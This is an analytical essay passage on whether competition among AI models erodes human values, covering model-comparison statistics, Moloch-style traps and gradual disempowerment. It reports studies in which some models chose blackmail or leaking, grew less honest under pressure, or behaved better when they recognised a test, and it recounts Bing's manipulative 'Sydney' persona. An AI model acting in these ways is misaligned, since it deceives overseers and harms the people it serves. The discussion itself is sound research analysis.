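A tree of n models gives n − 1 contrasts. If traits change at random and independently along each branch, the contrasts are independent observations even though the models are not.

Suppose developers X and Y have each released two pairs of closely related models. X's models happen to be more capable and more honest than Y's.

| Developer | Pair | Capability and honesty of one model | Capability and honesty of the other |
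|---|---|---|---|
| X | First | 67, 73 | 73, 67 |
| X | Second | 67, 67 | 73, 73 |
| Y | First | 43, 49 | 49, 43 |
| Y | Second | 43, 43 | 49, 49 |

Across all eight models, the Pearson correlation between capability and honesty is 0.94. By a standard test, the probability of a correlation this strong arising by chance would be less than one in a thousand. But among each developer's own models, the correlation is zero.

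To calculate the contrasts, we assume a branch length of 2 between the two models of a pair and an adjusted length of 32 between the two developers.

| Comparison | Difference in capability | Difference in honesty | Capability contrast | Honesty contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, first pair | 6 | −6 | 4.2 | −4.2 |
| X, second pair | 6 | 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Y, first pair | 6 | −6 | 4.2 | −4.2 |
| Y, second pair | 6 | 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
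| Between X's pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between Y's pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X and Y | 24 | 24 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The sign of a contrast depends only on which model comes first, so the correlation uses deviations from zero, not from the average. Dividing the sum of the products, 18, by the sum of the squares, 90, gives a correlation of 0.2. The large difference between the developers now counts as one observation out of seven.

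The result depends on the tree. If the branch length between X and Y were only 2, their contrast would be 17 on both traits and the correlation would be 0.8. So one unusual developer can still dominate it if the tree makes the two companies look closely related. It helps to look at the contrasts within each developer separately.

Such trees are hard to draw for AI models. Linguists have used similar methods for languages, and *Computational Typology* (2025) warns that simply adjusting for each language family ignores the structure inside it. It adds that the trees don't connect families with no demonstrable common ancestor. The same problem arises for models that different companies trained from scratch. A model can also learn from several others at once, which a branching tree can't represent.

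When developers don't disclose a model's ancestry, researchers can estimate it from the model's answers. *PhyloLM* (2024) recovered the known family tree of five Mistral models this way. But *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared PhyloLM with another measure of difference between models, and the two ranked pairs of models differently. A correction for ancestry could therefore depend on which measure the researcher chooses.

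### Comparisons within one developer

Comparing models from the same developer is a simpler, partial remedy. Wang and colleagues did this for six developers with at least four models each. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks was positive for some developers and negative for others, with an average of −0.14. For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the average correlation was 0.26. In Petrova and Burden's results, Alibaba's largest Qwen model behaved better than its smaller ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than Mistral Small 3.2.

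A newer model may behave better because its developer's methods have improved. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would continue bad behaviour that researchers had inserted into their earlier replies. Claude 3 Haiku refused about 58% of the time and its successor, Claude 4.5 Haiku, about 92%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is larger than Claude 4.5 Haiku but was released slightly earlier, refused 76% of the time, so release date predicted the results better than size did.

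Successive flagship models usually differ in both capability and values. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. It is unclear from this comparison whether greater capability or better training made the model safer. OpenAI adds in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

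Spending may also explain some of the differences between companies. A developer with a large budget can pay for more computing power and more alignment research. Petrova and Burden found that closed models scored 0.65 points higher than open ones on their five-point scale, and suggest that the major laboratories invest more in alignment. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B came seventh of 24, so openness itself doesn't seem to prevent a high score.

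If developers' budgets explain the correlation between capability and values, it could disappear as soon as a rich developer stopped paying for alignment. Until then, selection for capability would still favour the values of well-funded developers, even if those values had no direct effect on success.

Capability may also affect how much values change in later training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 13 models on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Larger models deteriorated more, with a correlation of 0.67. This result came mainly from models above 200 billion parameters, and the smallest models barely changed. If this pattern holds for other kinds of training, the most capable lineages could be the most exposed to transmission bias from careless fine-tuning.

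### Models that recognise tests

All of these studies infer values from behaviour in tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Suppose two models misbehave in 20% of situations they take to be real and never in a test they recognise. If the weaker model recognises 10% of tests and the stronger one 60%, the weaker model will misbehave in 18% of tests (0.9 × 20%) and the stronger one in 8% (0.4 × 20%). Researchers would conclude that more capable models behave better, although these two behave identically outside tests.

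Researchers disagree about how much models' ability to recognize tests increases with capability. They usually measure this ability by the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is chance. The detector may be the model itself or a simple program that reads the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported a regular increase with model size across 15 models from four families. It left out Qwen models because their results were anomalous.

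*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found that the regular trend did not hold within two model families. Among Qwen 2.5 models, the score rose from 0.71 for the smallest to 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, then fell to 0.69 at 7 billion. Among Gemma 2 models, it fell steadily from 0.76 to 0.59 as size increased. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found an average gain of only 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family.

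These are open models, mostly far weaker than today's leading systems. The best one in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* scored 0.71, below a human baseline of 0.82. The trend could be steeper among leading models, where it would most distort comparisons.

### Which dispositions track capability

The relationship with capability is best established for moral and factual knowledge, which is part of capability rather than a value. The evidence about values is weaker, partly because *Safetywashing*, *Utility Engineering* and the MASK benchmark come from overlapping teams at the Center for AI Safety and mostly cover models that have since been surpassed.

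| Disposition | Pattern as capability or size increases | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what people consider right | Rises strongly | Firm for the models tested in 2024 |
| Leaning left | Common at all sizes, stronger in larger open models | The lean is well supported; the trend rests on few models and may partly reflect noise |
| Having preferences similar to other models' | Rises | Tentative, because noise could produce it |
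| Having coherent preferences | Rises in one study, not in another | Disputed |
| Being honest under pressure | Falls with training compute | Moderate for models up to early 2025; scoring may exaggerate it |
| Sycophancy | Rises in some tests, falls in others | No general pattern |
| Disliking coercive power | Rises | Tentative, from stated preferences in one study |
| Blackmail, leaks and misaligned business messages | No clear trend | Weak, because samples are small |
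| General good behaviour | Rises across developers | Moderate as an association, weak as an effect of capability |

### Counting models or counting use

These correlations give every model equal weight, however many people use it. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. The average of the two rates is 43%, but if o3-mini made 99% of the decisions and Mistral Large the rest, only about 2% of all decisions would be blackmail or leaking.

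Weighting by use can also reverse a correlation. In the example with developers X and Y, suppose customers used only the first pair of X's models. One has a capability of 67 and an honesty of 73, and the other has a capability of 73 and an honesty of 67. Among agents in use, the more capable model would then be less honest, although the correlation across all eight models is 0.94.

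## What follows for arguments that human values will erode gradually?

Tests of existing models can't show what many generations of competition would do to values, and predictions are often pessimistic. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites a 2002 paper in which Bostrom listed the slow loss of humanity's core values through evolution as an existential risk. He thought that early choices might decide the outcome, even if the loss itself took a long time.

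1. AI agents differ in their values.
2. Successors inherit the values of the agents they derive from.
3. Some values that people care about reduce their holders' fitness.
4. Competition lasts long enough for the differences in fitness to add up.
5. Therefore those values dwindle until hardly any agent holds them.

Neutrality contradicts only the third premise. If values are neutral, agents can differ, copy their values faithfully and compete forever without changing any value's expected share. Independence between capability and values doesn't contradict even that one. In the earlier population where value A reduced its holders' copies by 10%, A was equally common among strong and weak agents, yet its share fell from 30% to 13% in ten rounds. Evidence that highly capable agents can be kind therefore doesn't refute the erosion argument, because kind agents may still leave fewer successors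 than equally capable rivals.

Human values could also lose influence in ways that don't involve selection among AI agents.

| Route | What happens | Effect of neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Agents with human-compatible values leave fewer successors | Blocks it |
| Loss of leverage | Companies and states no longer need people's work or consent | None |
| Biased redesign | Successors systematically lack values that their parents had | None |
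| Drift | Luck decides which agents leave successors | Expected shares stay the same, but variety disappears |

### Alexander's traps

The best-known version of the argument is Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). It uses the name of an ancient demon for competition that nobody controls and that leaves everyone worse off. Somebody finds that they can get ahead by giving up something they value, and their rivals have to do the same or lose. Once everyone has done it, nobody is ahead, and the thing they gave up is gone. Alexander's examples include arms races, families that need two incomes because other families have them, and politicians who support ever longer prison sentences to avoid looking soft on crime.

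Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, a set of excerpts with commentary, adds a local example. Schools moved the start of term from late to early August to give pupils more time to prepare for end-of-year tests. If every school does this, none has an advantage, and families lose part of their summer. Competition has changed what people do but not their values. The parents still want their August holiday, and they could get it back if the schools agreed on a common start date.

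Many of Alexander's traps are like this, and neutrality doesn't prevent them. An agreement can stop this kind of waste, even between the civilisations that burned galaxies to win a race. But once selection has replaced the agents that held a value, nobody is left to want such an agreement, so the loss is harder to reverse.

Alexander also gives four reasons why competition hasn't already reduced everyone to bare subsistence: spare resources, physical limits on what people can sacrifice, competition that happens to reward what people want, and coordination. AI could weaken the first two, since agents that copy themselves quickly can use up spare resources and machines don't need sleep. The third works only as long as people have money to spend and votes to cast. Alexander considers only coordination a good reason.

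The economist Robin Hanson objects on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that Alexander has "no empirical or theoretical proof" that competition will strip our descendants of everything they value. Another reply, on the blog Nintil, is that niceness can win if people are, say, 95% selfish instead of completely selfish. A little altruism could help people keep agreements. But if that altruism made people grow more slowly, selection would act against it as it would against any other value that slows growth, so this reply also depends on the third premise. Carlsmith likewise asks exactly how uncompetitive each kind of goodness is, even in the limit.

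There is some evidence of such costs in current models. A 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou, presented in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, describes misalignment emerging when language models compete for audiences in advertising, elections and social media. However, if developers train a model on what wins an audience, the model changes at first because they redesigned it. Selection begins when customers then abandon the models whose developers refused to do this.

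### How long a small cost takes

Suppose 99% of agents hold a value and the rest leave 1% more successors in each generation. The ratio of holders to non-holders then shrinks by a factor of 1.01 per generation. To reduce the value's share to 1%, the ratio has to go from 99:1 to 1:99, a change by a factor of 99², or 9,801. If rivals leave 1 + s successors for each one that a holder leaves, this takes

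t = ln 9,801 / ln(1 + s)

generations.

| Rivals' advantage per generation | Generations | If a generation lasts six months | If a generation lasts one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,195 | 4,600 years | 176 years |
| 1% | 924 | 462 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 96 | 48 years | 22 months |
| 100% | 13 | 6.6 years | 3 months |

The decline is hard to notice at first. If a value carries a 1% disadvantage, 97% of the population still holds it after 100 generations, and a majority holds it for 462. Disadvantages also add up across values. If ten values each have a 1% disadvantage, agents with none of them will displace agents with all ten in about 92 generations.

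Both time scales in the table are plausible for AI. A developer might replace its main model every six months, while a company could move work from one running agent to another every week. But shorter generations speed up erosion only if the disadvantage of holding the value stays the same in each generation. If agents that hold the value fall behind by 1% a year, splitting the year into 52 rounds reduces the disadvantage to about 0.02% per round, and the decline still takes 924 years.

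Competition may end long before that. One developer could win outright, or the main competitors could agree on terms that fix the mix of values. Millidge suspects that a world of many AIs may eventually produce a single dominant mind, because the world could enter that state but not leave it.

Suppose there is a 1% chance in each generation that competition ends in one of these ways. With a 1% disadvantage, competition has about a one in 11,000 chance of lasting the necessary 924 generations, and the value's expected share when competition ends is about 95%. If a single winner emerges and each agent is equally likely to win, this is also the probability that the winner holds the value. With a 10% disadvantage, competition has a 38% chance of lasting the necessary 96 generations, and the expected share at the end is about 37%. Nobody knows the real chance that competition ends in a given generation,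 but the comparison shows that a disadvantage does little damage if it is much smaller than that chance.

These figures assume a large population. With only about ten independent lineages, the 1/N rule of thumb implies that chance would outweigh a 1% disadvantage. Chance would probably make one value universal within a few dozen generations.

### When people are no longer needed

A proof that values are neutral in competition among AI agents would not refute the main argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit and colleagues think people's influence over the economy, culture and the state could shrink even if every AI system did what its users asked.

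People influence these systems partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues consider the second reason more important. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Most people have money because companies need their work, and that money gives companies a reason to make what people want.

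States similarly depend on taxpayers, and on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments funded by taxes from AI companies. In culture, an ideology that ruins its followers has usually disappeared with them. If AI systems could keep it alive, it could do more harm before it died out.

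People could lose influence while becoming richer. For example, workers might receive 60 of an economy's total income of 100. If AI raises the total to 1,000 and the same people receive 100 in wages and benefits, they can buy two thirds more than before. But their share of spending falls from 60% to 10%, so producers have much less reason to care what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse case, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford even necessities.

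None of this requires AI agents' values to change. An agent that faithfully serves a company will pursue the company's interests, whether or not the company still needs workers or human customers. If most agents cared about people for their own sake, it would be less dangerous for people to lose their economic power, because they would depend on agents that wished them well. Neutrality would help preserve that concern if the founding models had it, but it wouldn't create it.

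Selection also acts on the organisations that use AI agents. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human supervision to lose business to those that don't, and countries that rely on people for defence or administration to fall behind. Keeping people in charge would then put an organisation at a disadvantage, even if every value an AI might hold is neutral. So a proof that values are neutral among agents doesn't extend to selection among the firms and governments that use them.

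Human values could begin to erode while people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If these teams are more productive than people working alone, but their work reflects human values less well, economically and culturally important work could move away from human values even while people still take part in it.

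One reply is that people will notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects protest, political conflict and changes in public attitudes to redirect the process or even reverse it. These reactions could begin before people have lost influence. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers act on what they expect. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could set off a social upheaval before the technology arrives.

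Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that the pressures spread from one system to another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder to protect workers through politics. Jedlička is right that this leaves out much of what people might do, and a smooth decline without serious opposition seems unlikely. But strikes, tax revolts and mass protest work best while employers and governments need people. Most of the history he draws on comes from periods when they did, so it is much better evidence that early resistance could work than that late resistance could. Conflict can also speed up the adoption of AI, as military rivalry between the United States and China may already be doing.

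### Redesign and copying errors

Biased redesign can erode a widespread value much faster than selection does. If training removes a value from 1% of its holders' successors each generation and nobody restores it, the value's share falls from 99% to 36% in 100 generations and to 1% in 457. If selection alone acted, and holders had a 1% fitness disadvantage, the share would still be 97% after 100 generations. Selection is slow at first because it depends on non-holders multiplying, and they start out rare, whereas redesign turns holders into non-holders from the start.

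Traits can spread between AI models without anyone intending it, as happened with a character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, defensive or manipulative. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The pattern could spread without making any model more successful, because models easily learned and reproduced it. Several developers now train their products to avoid it.

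Selection can also offset the loss of a value, but only if the value helps its holders compete. If holders of a value leave 10% more successors than other agents, the value settles at 89% of the population even though 1% of its holders' successors lose it in every generation. A neutral value with the same rate of loss eventually disappears unless designers put it back. People who want a value to last therefore have reason to hope that it gives its holders some advantage, with neutrality as the second-best case.

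Drift favours no value over another, but it eventually leaves only one. It doesn't bias the outcome against someone who wants a particular value to prevail, but someone who wants many ways of life to continue will almost certainly not get that.

Accidental changes may damage complicated values more than simple ones. Suppose a value has 100 parts that must all stay intact, and each part has a 0.1% chance of damage per generation. The complete value survives in 37% of lines of descent after ten generations, and in fewer than 1% after 50. A goal with only one part survives in 95% of lines after 50 generations. A simple goal such as making paperclips could therefore outlast human morality even if neither affects fitness.

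Millidge also argues that when competition relaxes, agents have room to change at random, and most random departures from a well-adapted design are bad. Alexander describes a similar conservative argument that societies, like genomes, are finely tuned, so most random changes will break something. He also gives the liberal reply that evolution tunes things for survival, not for human welfare. This reply is a good one for customs that merely helped a society win wars, but it is weaker for values that designers instilled in AI agents for people's benefit, because random changes to those values would usually make the agents worse for people.

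The example with 100 parts is probably too pessimistic, since a value can often survive the loss of a part. Running an exact copy of a model causes no errors. The danger comes from retraining and redesigning successors, and it grows with each round.

### Whether neutrality has to be exact

The natural objection to any argument from neutrality is that exact neutrality is very unlikely, because almost any difference in what agents say, refuse or spend could give some of them an advantage. Small, persistent disadvantages are much more plausible, and even a tiny one is enough to remove a value from a large population given unlimited time.

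The objection is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. If 99% of agents hold a value at the start, a majority will still hold it after 100 generations if its disadvantage is below about 4.7% per generation, and after 1,000 generations if its disadvantage is below about 0.46%. In practice, a value only needs to be close enough to neutral to keep its majority for as long as the competition lasts.

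Small differences can also favour human-compatible values. Customers may prefer an honest agent, and a law may exclude a dishonest one from the market. Because exact neutrality is improbable, selection will probably act on values to some extent, but this doesn't tell us in which direction. The erosion argument therefore needs specific reasons to expect selection against human values, such as Carlsmith's point that moral constraints rule out some profitable strategies, or Hendrycks's point that an agent willing to break the law has more options than one that isn't.

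These reasons apply to values that restrict behaviour during the competition, such as honesty, but not to goals that an agent can postpone. Selection would then erode particular parts of human morality and leave long-term goals largely intact. That loss would still be serious, but narrower than the one Alexander fears, in which competition destroys everything we value.

### What each case recommends

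If values are close to neutral, the founding models matter most, because each value's expected share of the population later is the same as its share at the start. Millidge recommends aligning as many AIs as possible, and he accepts somewhat different values as long as they overlap enough to be good for people. More independent lineages would slow drift and preserve minority values. Developers should also check whether each new model still has its predecessor's values, and could keep exact copies of trusted versions in service.

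Some of this advice backfires if selection is strong. Variety adds competitors, including ruthless ones, and selection works faster when agents differ more in fitness. Faithful copying doesn't preserve a value that puts agents at a disadvantage, because the agents that hold it leave too few successors. People would have to change what competition rewards, for example by making developers pay for harm to outsiders so that deception stops being profitable, or use training to restore the value. If rivals without the value leave 10% more successors, restoring it in about 9% of those successors every generation cancels their advantage.

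Loss of leverage calls for measures aimed at institutions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue to support people and their participation in important industries, and developing AI delegates that can represent people's interests while keeping pace with competitors. They also want statistics such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These would show whether people are losing influence, but showing whether the agents' values are changing would require a separate survey of models, weighted by computing power.

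People who argue that human values will erode gradually regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that adopt it alone may fall behind, as careful companies can when their rivals cut corners. With redistribution, if most people live on payments from the state, they depend on its goodwill at the same time as it stops depending on their taxes.

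Alexander's own, far more drastic solution is "a Gardener over the entire universe", an authority that promotes human values and is powerful enough to prevent any competition that would destroy them. Competitors from outside could overrun a smaller garden. He acknowledges that with perfect central coordination "you risk Stalin", while complete freedom leaves everyone in the traps.

In an essay on control in the age of advanced AI, Carlsmith observes that Alexander ends up accepting much of that risk. Carlsmith makes a similar point about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks someone may have to use AI to stop everybody else from building a system that destroys the world. Yudkowsky illustrates the power this would require with the ability to burn all the GPUs, the chips AI runs on. Carlsmith asks what else someone with that power could do. Attempts to plan whole economies, design perfect cities or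 remake ecosystems have often gone badly. He thinks this history, along with traditions such as individual rights and checks and balances, should make people wary of anyone who seeks that much control, even for good ends.

Whether such an authority could be worth the risk depends heavily on how much human-compatible values disadvantage their holders, and for how long. If the disadvantage is 10% every few weeks, milder remedies might come too late. If it is 1% and a generation lasts six months, those values would keep their majority for more than two centuries, which leaves time to try changing incentives first. If values are neutral, giving no competitive advantage or disadvantage, there is no selection against human-compatible values for a Gardener to prevent. It would also create the largest possible founder effect, because any mistake in its values would apply everywhere and no rival would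 be left to correct it.
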